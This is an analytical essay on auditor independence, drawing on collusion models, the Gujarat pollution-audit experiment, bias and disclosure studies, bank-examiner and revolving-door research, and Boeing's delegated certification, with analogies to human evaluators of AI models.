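Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) conclude that an auditor may be of no use at all if managers can compromise her independence fairly easily and the organisation cannot commit itself in advance to auditing. In that case, even very stiff sanctions for fraud do not make the audit worthwhile, and the organisation has a reason to want an independent external auditor.

In *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, Acemoglu shows that an auditor and a manager can collude without a bribe. The auditor only has to expect future benefits from a continuing relationship, and the manager has to be able to influence those benefits and credibly threaten to do so. An engineer who tests AI models is in this position if her manager decides on her promotion, and so is an outside evaluator who hopes that the developer will renew his access. Neither of them needs to discuss an arrangement with anyone. The manager's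 threat is stronger if the board tends to interpret a disagreement between auditor and manager as a sign that the auditor is difficult to work with.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The following example is much simpler than the published models, and all its numbers are made up. Suppose a system has 100 faults. An insider detects 80 of them and reports a share *q* of those. An outsider detects only 40 but reports them all. The insider reports 80 × *q* faults, which is more than the outsider reports only if *q* exceeds 0.5. An insider who withholds a third of her findings still reports about 53 faults. One who withholds two thirds reports about 27, so the organisation would have learned more from the outsider.

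Counting faults in this way overstates the insider's value as an auditor, because any faults she withholds will probably be those that would delay a release or embarrass her manager. A report that lists 60 minor faults and none of the serious ones could be worse than a short report by someone who knew less.

An organisation can also use both auditors. If the insider reports half of what she finds, and the outsider is as likely to find a fault she reports as one she doesn't, their reports together cover 64 faults. That is more than either report covers alone, but fewer than the 80 the insider knows about.

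Random re-checks could get her to report the rest. Suppose outsiders re-check a share *r* of the areas that the insider has declared sound. Keeping quiet about a fault gains her 10 units. A re-check has a 0.4 chance of finding the fault, and if it does, she loses 100 units. Her expected loss is *r* × 0.4 × 100, or 40*r*. She gains by staying silent only if this is less than 10, which means *r* is below 0.25. If outsiders re-check slightly more than a quarter of those areas, an insider who weighs only these gains and losses will report all 80 faults.

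The required rate depends heavily on the other numbers.

| Case | Gain from silence | Chance that a re-check finds the fault | Penalty | Re-check rate at which silence stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 0.4 | 100 | 25% |
| The insider owns shares and gains more | 20 | 0.4 | 100 | 50% |
| The penalty is milder | 10 | 0.4 | 50 | 50% |
| The re-checker has the insider's access | 10 | 0.8 | 100 | 12.5% |
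| The insider gains a great deal | 50 | 0.4 | 100 | None |

In the last case, the auditor gains by staying silent even if outsiders re-check everything, because the expected loss never exceeds 40. An organisation that gives its safety engineers large shareholdings may therefore be unable to deter silence through re-checks without a much larger penalty. Giving the re-checkers better access is easier, because it halves the number of re-checks without harsher penalties.

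The penalty is the weakest part of the example. An insider who reports everything she finds will still miss 20 of the 100 faults. If the threat of a penalty stops her from hiding faults, any fault that a re-check uncovers must be one she missed, and the organisation would be punishing her for a mistake. To avoid this, it needs evidence that she knew about the fault, such as a test log that shows the bad result. Few employers would impose a severe penalty without such evidence, and most good engineers would refuse a job where that could happen.

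### If the second auditor can be bribed too

The re-checker in the example is honest, like the external auditor in the 1993 model. In their prisoner's dilemma paper, Kofman and Lawarrée drop this assumption and consider the case where every available auditor would take a bribe. A third auditor could watch the second, but then somebody would have to watch the third.

The proposed solution is to make two auditors check each other. Both examine the same manager at the same time and report separately. If their reports differ, the auditor who told the truth can prove it and receives a reward, while the other pays a penalty. If the manager's secret is worth 10 to him, he will spend no more than 10 on bribes in total, so he can offer each auditor at most 5. A reward and a penalty of slightly more than 5 each are then enough. If an auditor expects the other to tell the truth, the penalty for lying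 is larger than the bribe. If she expects the other to lie, the reward for exposing the lie is larger than the bribe.

Kofman and Lawarrée note that the two auditors must not be able to communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. Communication and repeated meetings are hard to prevent where few people are qualified to do the work. Two evaluators of AI models, for example, may well have worked together at a previous job.

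The arrangement also doubles the cost of auditing. The organisation can save money by sending the second auditor only some of the time and raising the penalty to compensate. With corruptible auditors, this works only if the organisation sometimes, but not always, tells the second auditor that she is second, and keeps the manager from finding out whether she knows. An auditor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can claim a reward for exposing it, so she will want more than the manager can profitably pay, since he has already paid once.

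Few organisations will ever run such a scheme, but it shows how much the simple arithmetic of random re-checks depends on the assumption that the re-checker is honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) tested some of these remedies over two years with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, each of the more polluting plants there had been required to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

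The formal rules for auditors were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Before the experiment, plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an audit of a typical textile plant with all its samples and laboratory tests cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently leaving out the measurements.

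The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system and left the others with the old one. For the 233 plants in the new system, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
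- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Their visits were unannounced, and half of them took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Re-checkers and auditors used the same equipment and procedures. The comparison of their readings covered six water pollutants and three air pollutants, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know that such visits could happen.

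Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, and the auditors' readings were 50 to 70 per cent higher.

The new system also lowered plants' average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, as measured by surveyors about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate audits would probably have reduced emissions less if the regulator had not punished any plants.

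The most telling comparison is between reports by the same firm. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new system, in which the plant did not pay its auditor, than under the old one, in which it did. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

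It is harder to say which of the four changes produced this result, because the researchers introduced three of them together. No group of plants had random assignment without re-checks, or re-checks without a change in who paid. The fourth change, the accuracy bonus, came a year later, and the researchers have some non-experimental evidence that it helped by itself.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. If the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in business, and re-checks do little to change that. Without re-checks, the plant can add a secret payment to the official fee. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to skip them, whoever assigned him to the plant. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results, because doing the work properly cost the average auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the fee rose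 by only about 21,000. Still, the higher fee gave some auditors more to lose if they were struck off.

The experiment supports adopting the whole package, but it doesn't show that any one part would work alone. An AI developer that paid its evaluators through an independent fund but kept the right to choose them could not cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence that this would work.

Two features of the experiment limit how widely its results apply. The auditors were outsiders who spent about three days a year at each plant, so the results show what happens when an outsider's fee stops depending on the audited body, but provide little evidence about employees. Pollution is also easy to re-check. A second team can measure the same pipe a week later and expect roughly the same number, unless the plant's output has changed. Anyone with access to an AI model can rerun a test on it in much the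 same way, but there is no similar measurement for checking the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In response to the results, the Gujarat regulator began changing its regulations to make audits independent, according to 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the research.

### Auditors who believe their own verdicts

An auditor who records a reading he never took knows he is making it up, and the insider in the economists' models knowingly weighs a gain against a penalty. But an auditor who spends a week on ambiguous evidence and concludes that things are probably fine may not realise that her salary influenced her.

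Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this moral seduction in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. One explanation is that self-interest affects judgement quickly and without effort, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. By the time an auditor reminds herself to be fair, she has already begun to find one reading of the evidence more natural.

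Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people believe their biased judgements or only profess them. Participants affiliated with a party that wanted a particular answer made public statements and gave private judgements, for which they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants who were only being loyal in public should have dropped the bias in private, where it brought no benefit. Their private judgements were biased in the same direction as their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they had said.

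Professional auditors show a similar tendency. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), a management magazine article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment with 139 auditors from a large accounting firm. Each auditor judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 per cent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside investor. The bias is more striking because these auditors had no real client or fee to lose, but they also had no reason to be careful, since they could not be sued.

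The best experiment of this kind took place in forensic psychology. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All received the same case files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others believed the defence had. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

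In real trials, lawyers can look for experts who already agree with them, so a difference between the two sides' experts proves little. Here the experts were assigned to sides at random, so the difference must come from their belief about who employed them. The difference was larger on the scale that required more personal judgement, where it exceeded half a standard deviation. It was smaller on the other scale, which relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions and so left the experts less room to disagree.

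This pattern suggests where an insider's judgement needs the most protection. The engineer has little room to favour her employer when she counts how many dangerous requests its filter blocked, but much more when she decides whether the requests were realistic or whether, given the results, the model is safe enough to release. An organisation could leave the counting to her and have someone else make those decisions, ideally before hearing her opinion.

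Sincere bias also weakens the case for penalties. Suppose the insider who finds 80 faults and reports 40 is knowingly hiding 20 of the others and has persuaded herself that the remaining 20 are harmless. Re-checks with a heavy penalty would make her report the 20 she is hiding, for a total of 60. They would have much less effect on the 20 she considers harmless, because she does not think she is taking a risk by leaving them out. The organisation can still find some of these faults by re-checking, but it cannot rely on the threat of a penalty to make her report them.

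An experiment by King (2002), *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game*, gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Participants played managers and auditors, and the managers could send friendly, non-binding messages, which made the auditors too trusting. When the auditors belonged to a group of their own, with its own norms, the bias disappeared. A profession or a separate team may therefore protect judgement in a way that a warning about bias does not. King's groups existed only for the length of an experiment, so they may understate the effect of a real profession, but they also had no employer who could dissolve them.

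Some researchers who study self-serving bias have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. Duflo and colleagues saw their Gujarat experiment partly as a test of this idea, and the same audit firms became far more truthful once their incentives changed. "Impossible" is therefore too strong, at least for pollution readings, though an expert's opinion on how dangerous somebody is may be harder to correct.

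### Disclosure that makes advice worse

Many of the rules for auditors rely on disclosure. Disclosure remedies sincere bias only if it doesn't change the advice and readers discount that advice by about the right amount. Both conditions failed in a well-known experiment.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and got advice from another student who had a closer look. Estimators earned more if they were accurate. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, but others earned more if the estimate was high.

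Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $20 if the estimator did not know about it, and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were worse than those of people who had heard nothing about a conflict, and their advisers earned more.

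There are two likely reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who expects the other person to discount his figure may raise it in advance, as a seller does before haggling. He may also feel that he has been fair by giving a warning, and that the other person is now responsible for what follows. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports further experiments that support both explanations. It also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A legislator who reads a developer's risk report may therefore gain more from an independent review of the same evidence than from a note about the authors' shares.

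But the result depends on the setting. The students with the coin jars were strangers who would not meet again, and advisers lost nothing by exaggerating. Cain, whose doctoral dissertation is largely about the shortcomings of disclosure, also considers which kinds of organisation lessen or worsen them.

Church and Kuang (2009) changed this in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* by letting people who received advice punish an adviser, at a cost to themselves. Disclosure combined with sanctions did curb biased advice. This makes sense because someone who knows about a conflict of interest knows where to look for exaggeration, and an adviser who expects punishment has a reason not to exaggerate. A company's board can punish its head of internal audit, but a member of the public who reads a declaration of interests at the back of an audit report has no such power over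 the auditor.

Advisers in the coin experiment also had no choice about whether to have a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, gave advisers that choice. Across three experiments, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid having one, apparently because they preferred to have nothing to declare. A disclosure rule can therefore reduce conflicts of interest before anyone reads a disclosure. For example, an engineer who must list her shares in every report may decide to sell them.

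That only helps with ties that a person can give up, and she cannot give up her salary without giving up the job. The coin experiment is the closer parallel for ties like her salary, and a disclosure rule for them should come with either a penalty for exaggeration or a second opinion from somebody without the tie.

### From students to salaried experts

Although a student with a jar of coins is in a different position from an engineer with ten years' experience, experiments like these can show that a conflict of interest *causes* biased judgement, because chance decides who has the conflict. They can also show that a small conflict is enough. If a few dollars or an imaginary client can bias a judgement, people don't have to be greedy or corrupt to be biased.

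The experiments cannot show how large the bias is in a real job. An employee's mortgage, shares and friendships at work may all strengthen the bias over the years. She may also be restrained by a professional reputation, colleagues who review her work, and a reasonable fear of being the person who approved a disaster, none of which restrains a student. Applying the 30 per cent from the accounting experiment to an AI developer's safety team is therefore a guess, and it could be too high or too low.

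One-off tasks also leave out Acemoglu's mechanism, in which an auditor goes easy on a manager because she expects to deal with him for years. A participant who leaves after an hour has no such expectation, so laboratory experiments may understate the problem on this point. On the other hand, people who do the same kind of audit repeatedly may learn from their mistakes, if they find out about them. A pollution auditor in Gujarat's new system learned how far his readings were from the re-checks. An engineer who approves a model that then causes no visible harm learns very little, since the model may have been safe or the lack of harm may have been luck.

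The experiments with professionals deserve more weight than those with students. The forensic experts were paid to do a task from their own work, and the Gujarat auditors were running their businesses. The experts responded to who they thought had hired them, and the auditors to who paid them. The other laboratory results are less independent of one another than they look, because Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore worked on so many of them, and the 2011 experiments on disclosure were by the same three people as the original. It would be good for other researchers to repeat the coin experiment with working auditors and larger sums.

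None of these experiments followed salaried employees who audited their own employer for years. Researchers could hardly assign such careers at random, so they have looked for the effect in the records of real auditors and inspectors.

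## Statistical studies of internal auditors, inspectors and bank examiners

The record of a real audit contains the faults the auditor reported, but not the ones she missed or left out. If she reported few, the place may have been well run, or she may have been lenient. Auditors with ties to the audited body may also work in different places from auditors without them, so a simple comparison of their reports can mislead. Researchers therefore look for cases where different auditors examine the same place. They have found good cases among factories and banks, but studies of internal auditors usually have to compare one company with another.

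### Internal auditors who expect to become managers

In many large companies, internal audit is a stage in a management career. An accountant spends a few years on the audit team, learns how the business works, and then takes a job in one of the divisions she audited. While she is an auditor, she has a reason to stay on good terms with her future colleagues. She may also leave around the time she becomes good at auditing.

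Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality*, cite a finding by the Institute of Internal Auditors that most Fortune 500 companies systematically move internal auditors into management. They interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of boards' audit committees about the effects, then tested the resulting ideas on company data. Companies that rotated their auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality than those that did not, meaning roughly that their accounts were a less reliable guide to their finances.

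Christ and colleagues found that three arrangements reduced the harm: keeping the same leaders or supervisors in internal audit while other staff rotated, oversight by the board's audit committee, and oversight and direction by management. The last is a little surprising, because managers are the people a rotating auditor might want to please. Part of the harm may come from inexperience, which guidance can correct, and not only from career hopes.

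The main rival explanation is selection, because companies choose how to staff internal audit. A company that treats it as a training programme may care less about financial controls in general, and its accounts might be just as poor if its auditors stayed in internal audit for their whole careers. Selection could also explain why some arrangements appear to help, since a company with an attentive audit committee probably does other things well too.

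Outside accountants must decide how far to rely on a client's internal auditors. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) found that outside accountants charge higher fees to companies that train future managers in internal audit. In an accompanying experiment, they judged the internal auditors at such companies to be less objective but no less competent. Accountants who trust the internal auditors less have to do more of the testing themselves, which would explain the higher fees, though these companies might also be riskier clients for other reasons. Either way, the study measures what accountants believe about internal auditors, and those beliefs could be wrong.

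The conflict of interest is greatest when the head of audit is also on a temporary rotation. She may have come from the finance department and expect to return there, to work for the chief financial officer whose department she now audits. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* sets out the Institute's advice. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate her, and should look especially closely at how she covers the department she came from. If possible, she should report to someone outside that department.

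Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, combined several features of internal audit into one measure of quality. He found that companies with higher scores were less likely to have management misconduct, even after allowing for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor. Part of this link may exist because honest managers are more willing to pay for good auditors.

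Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) treat competence and independence as jointly important in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*. This fits the earlier example with 100 faults, where the insider's value depended on both. A company gains little from training auditors who are afraid to report faults, or from protecting auditors who don't know where to look for them.

### Auditors who return to the same factory

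Clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits by one of the world's largest companies that do this work, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked emergency exits, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit.

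The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences such as country and industry. They also adjusted for the number of previous audits, because factories fix some problems between visits. Auditors found nearly one fewer violation at a factory's second audit than at its first, and almost three fewer at its fourth. Without this adjustment, returning auditors would look lenient simply because they appear only at later audits, which find fewer violations.

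| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer | Familiarity |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more training course | About 2% more | Skill |
| The team's longest-serving member has more years at the audit company | More, but by less with each year | Skill |
| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No clear difference | Skill |
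| All women, compared with all men | 6% more | Skill, strictness or access to workers |
| Men and women, compared with all men | 7% more | Skill, strictness or access to workers |
| The factory or its agent pays, not the brand | 8% fewer | Financial conflict of interest |

Familiarity reduces the number of violations reported by about one for every three audits. Short and colleagues offer two explanations. An auditor who has met the managers before may have become friendly with them, or she may recheck the problems she noticed last time and overlook new ones. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A new colleague on the same team might catch the problems she overlooks, but friendship with the managers is a reason not to send her back.

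Another, more innocent explanation is that an auditor who knows a factory may recognise that an apparent violation isn't one. The researchers count every reported violation as real, so an auditor who stops reporting mistaken ones appears to become more lenient.

Training mattered more than familiarity in this sample. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation per audit than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. Roughly two extra courses offset the effect of having a returning auditor. A company that replaces a well-trained auditor with a novice only to avoid a repeat visit could therefore get a worse audit.

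Experience also made these private auditors stricter, although earlier studies had found experienced government inspectors more lenient. Experienced auditors may find more violations but also feel more confident about excusing some of them. In the factory audits, the first effect seems to have been stronger.

The differences between male and female auditors are harder to interpret. Workers in the audited factories were probably mostly women, and auditors told the researchers that these workers spoke more openly to female auditors. Female auditors may also follow the rules more strictly when deciding what to report. If access to workers is the main reason for the differences, they reflect what auditors can learn and have little to do with independence.

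Payment by the factory had twice the effect of a returning auditor, but a much smaller effect than the combined reforms in the Gujarat experiment. One possible reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, whereas the Gujarat plants chose their auditors and could reward leniency with more business. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies measured different things.

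All these results depend on how the audit company chose its teams. If it had sent returning auditors to factories that were improving quickly, those auditors would have had less to report. Its managers said they assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, and the researchers' additional tests found no sign of bias. The researchers still could not rule out a hidden difference and called for experiments that assign auditors at random.

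Several managers at audit companies said that sending the same auditor again saves time because she already knows the site and its staff. A client who wants a new auditor each time may have to pay for the extra time.

### Bank examiners who take turns

Bank supervision provides a better comparison, because American law determines when each examiner visits. Banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor. The Riegle Act of 1994 and the rules that followed let the two take turns, so that a bank would not have to go through two examinations in the same year. They alternate every year, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

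*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the records of these examinations from 1996 to 2010. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The rating covers the bank's capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market risk. It affects how much the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether regulators approve its mergers.

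Comparing two regulators would normally be unfair because banks can choose between them. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, changed its charter in 2007 after its regulators had become more critical of its business. If weak banks seek out lenient regulators, the data alone would not show whether a regulator with many failing banks had attracted weak banks or had let its banks become weak.

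The rotation removes this choice for a bank that stays in the programme. The date of the last examination determines which examiner comes next, regardless of the bank's condition. There is no reason for a bank's finances to get worse whenever a federal examiner is due and recover in time for the state examiner. If ratings fall at federal examinations and rise at state ones in bank after bank, the difference must come from the examiners.

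Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades in the sample and 69 per cent of those to a rating of 3 or worse. They made only 45 per cent of the upgrades, so state examiners reversed some of the federal examiners' severity. The difference appeared in every part of the rating but was largest for the quality of management, probably the part that depends most on the examiner's judgement. The bias in the experiment with forensic experts was also larger on the scale that required more judgement.

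Banks know the schedule, and some appear to tidy up their accounts before a federal visit. Federal examiners still gave worse ratings, so the true difference between the examiners may be larger than the measured one.

Under the tougher federal examiners, the same banks also acknowledged more bad loans, reported lower profits and held more capital. The researchers found no change in loan growth, which makes it less likely that federal examiners were restricting credit.

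To test which examiners were right, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government aid they received in the financial crisis. A bank was also more likely to become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5, if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners in the past. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap raised the likelihood by 40 per cent.

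The evidence on problem banks and failures is weaker. Ratings define which banks count as problem banks, so the examiners help determine the outcome as well as the prediction. Ratings don't define failures, but lenient states may differ from strict ones in many other ways. The rotation supports a causal claim about ratings and how banks respond to them, but not about failures.

The rotation also does not explain why state examiners were more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap widened where local unemployment was high, which suggests that state examiners worried that strictness would hurt the local economy. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for corruption, including the possibility that examiners hoped for jobs at banks. Their earlier draft (2012) listed regulatory capture, meaning undue influence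 by the industry, as a possible reason. The main result about ratings was the same in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than the explanations for it.

None of these examiners worked for the banks. If they softened their ratings out of concern for local jobs, an auditor can be lenient without gaining personally.

Alternation itself made supervision more lenient. Before it began, both supervisors oversaw a bank at the same time, and the researchers assume that the stricter view prevailed. In the two years after banks moved to alternating examinations, they received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks that had a single federal regulator throughout. A strict auditor every other year evidently does not have the same effect as one every year, especially if the lenient auditor can undo her decisions in between.

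### Whether future employers reward leniency

Many examiners and enforcement lawyers later work for the industry they supervised, a pattern often called the revolving door. Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, told PBS that regulators should be banned for life from working for financial institutions they have regulated. She worries that people avoid offending a possible employer.

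*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested two opposing hypotheses about how the prospect of such a job affects a regulator's work, using lawyers at the SEC. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, employers hire regulators for their leniency, so a regulator should go easy on them while she is still in office. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, employers hire regulators for their expertise, so she should pursue and win difficult cases to prove her ability.

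One study covered the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on civil lawsuits between 1990 and 2007. According to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which describes an earlier draft of the study, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive than their colleagues. They had been more likely to refer cases for criminal prosecution or to name a chief executive as a defendant. This supports the expertise hypothesis.

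But the result doesn't prove that the hope of a better job made anyone tougher. Law firms may hire the ablest lawyers, who would have been aggressive anyway. In a published response, Hayes (2015) discusses how the study measures the incentive to change jobs. This incentive is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a lawyer hoped for at the time. A lawyer who went easy on a firm and did not get the job would be counted as not having the incentive.

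Lawsuits are also a late stage of enforcement. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any litigation. A favour at that stage could prevent a lawsuit, so the case would never enter the data.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found broadly similar results for bank regulators. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, they collected more than 35,000 career histories from CVs that current and former regulators had posted online. They compared job moves with how actively regulators in each state were taking enforcement action against banks.

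Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for the banking industry during periods of intense enforcement, though even more people joined the regulatory agencies. If banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency, more should leave when enforcement is slack. The researchers consider their findings inconsistent with such an exchange of favours and consistent with what they call "regulatory schooling", in which regulators acquire knowledge that banks will pay for. Banks presumably need that knowledge most when enforcement is strict.

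These are statewide flows, so they cannot show how a particular examiner treated the bank that later hired her. Banks could have hired a few examiners for their leniency and most for their expertise, and the total would look much the same. People who post a CV online may also be more interested in changing jobs than those who don't. In a blog post about the paper, the economist John Cochrane (2014) points out that much of it concerns business cycles and that it doesn't really get into the political economy of the question. He also notes that the moves are common, with about 10 per cent of the sample moving in one direction or the other each year.

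A ban on regulators later working in the industry would make it harder to recruit and keep good people, and some of the most capable would probably not take the job at all. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of those who became regulators in 1988 were still regulators three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. Better-educated people tended to leave sooner.

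A cooling-off period does not cover everything a former official can do. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes Robert Khuzami, who had led the SEC's enforcement division. For one year, he could not personally appear before the agency for his new firm's clients, but he could advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. Khuzami cited research on SEC lawyers' careers as evidence that job moves do not weaken enforcement. POGO replied that such studies may not detect subtle effects.

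*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on whether job moves by SEC staff have weakened enforcement as inconclusive, which seems fair. The studies make it unlikely that most regulators who change jobs were lenient in exchange for the new job, but they do not rule out individual favours. They also mix different kinds of employer. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC has an obvious reason to hire a formidable opponent. A company that hires its own auditor may want her skill, but it also benefits directly if she was lenient beforehand. The findings on SEC lawyers are therefore weak support for letting an AI evaluator negotiate a job with the developer she is evaluating.

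### Faults that nobody reported

Most of these studies compare the faults that different auditors reported, and none can count the faults that all of them left out. Suppose a new team reports an average of 6.5 violations at a factory, and a team with a returning auditor reports 6.2. If the factory has seven violations, both teams reported nearly all of them. If it has 20, both left out about two thirds. The difference between the teams is 4 or 5 per cent in either case, so it does not measure how good either audit was.

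Comparisons also fail when auditors share a weakness. If state and federal examiners both trust the same faulty estimate of a loan's value, their ratings agree and the bank looks sound. If every internal auditor in a company knows that the chief executive dislikes a certain question, replacing one auditor with another won't get it answered.

Some unreported faults are discovered later, when a bank fails or a company corrects its accounts, and researchers can then check whether anybody had raised a warning. But many faults never cause visible damage, and studies of existing records seldom include re-checks like those in Gujarat.

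The records are also old. The factory audits end in 2009, the bank examinations in 2010 and the SEC lawsuits in 2007. They don't show what an auditor noticed but decided not to write down, or who persuaded her not to. Investigators need her notes and emails, and usually her testimony, to find that out, and they tend to obtain these only after something has gone badly wrong.

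## Case histories from aircraft certification and bank supervision

In the United States, auditors have worked inside Boeing and the largest banks for decades. At Boeing, company employees approve designs and aircraft under authority delegated by the regulator. At the banks, the regulator's employees work on the premises all year. After each arrangement failed, investigators learned from internal documents and interviews with staff about concerns that had never appeared in an official finding.

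### How Boeing employees approve Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design before an American manufacturer can sell it. The law lets the agency delegate much of this work, and since 2005 it has done so mainly through a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes the system. In outline, it has four steps:

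1. The manufacturer sets out how the design will meet the safety requirements, and the FAA decides which approvals to keep and which to delegate.
2. The manufacturer has a unit of delegated employees. For each delegated task, one of them checks the tests and analyses and decides whether the design complies.
3. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on what it considers the greatest risks, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
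4. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA can let delegated employees issue these too.

In principle, the manufacturer has to show that an aircraft complies, and the FAA has to find that it does. Under delegation, one employee of the manufacturer may show compliance and a colleague may make the finding on the FAA's behalf.

The company selects the delegated employees. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2011 that the new system had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving them. They are also on the company's payroll (Stars and Stripes, 2021), and many have ordinary engineering duties. A whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee gives an extreme example. A man named Kucera had to prepare General Electric engines to pass conformity tests and also run those tests for the FAA. He said this "would cross a line that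 should not be crossed". Even under the most lenient category in ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body must keep those two jobs separate.

The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because it has too few staff to do it all and because the manufacturers' engineers know the product better. Congress has also encouraged delegation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The agency was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In practice, delegation went much further, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

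### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, so one wrong reading could trigger it repeatedly while the pilots tried to climb.

In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These numbers don't show how important each task was, but the House committee and other investigators concluded that the FAA had delegated work it should have kept.

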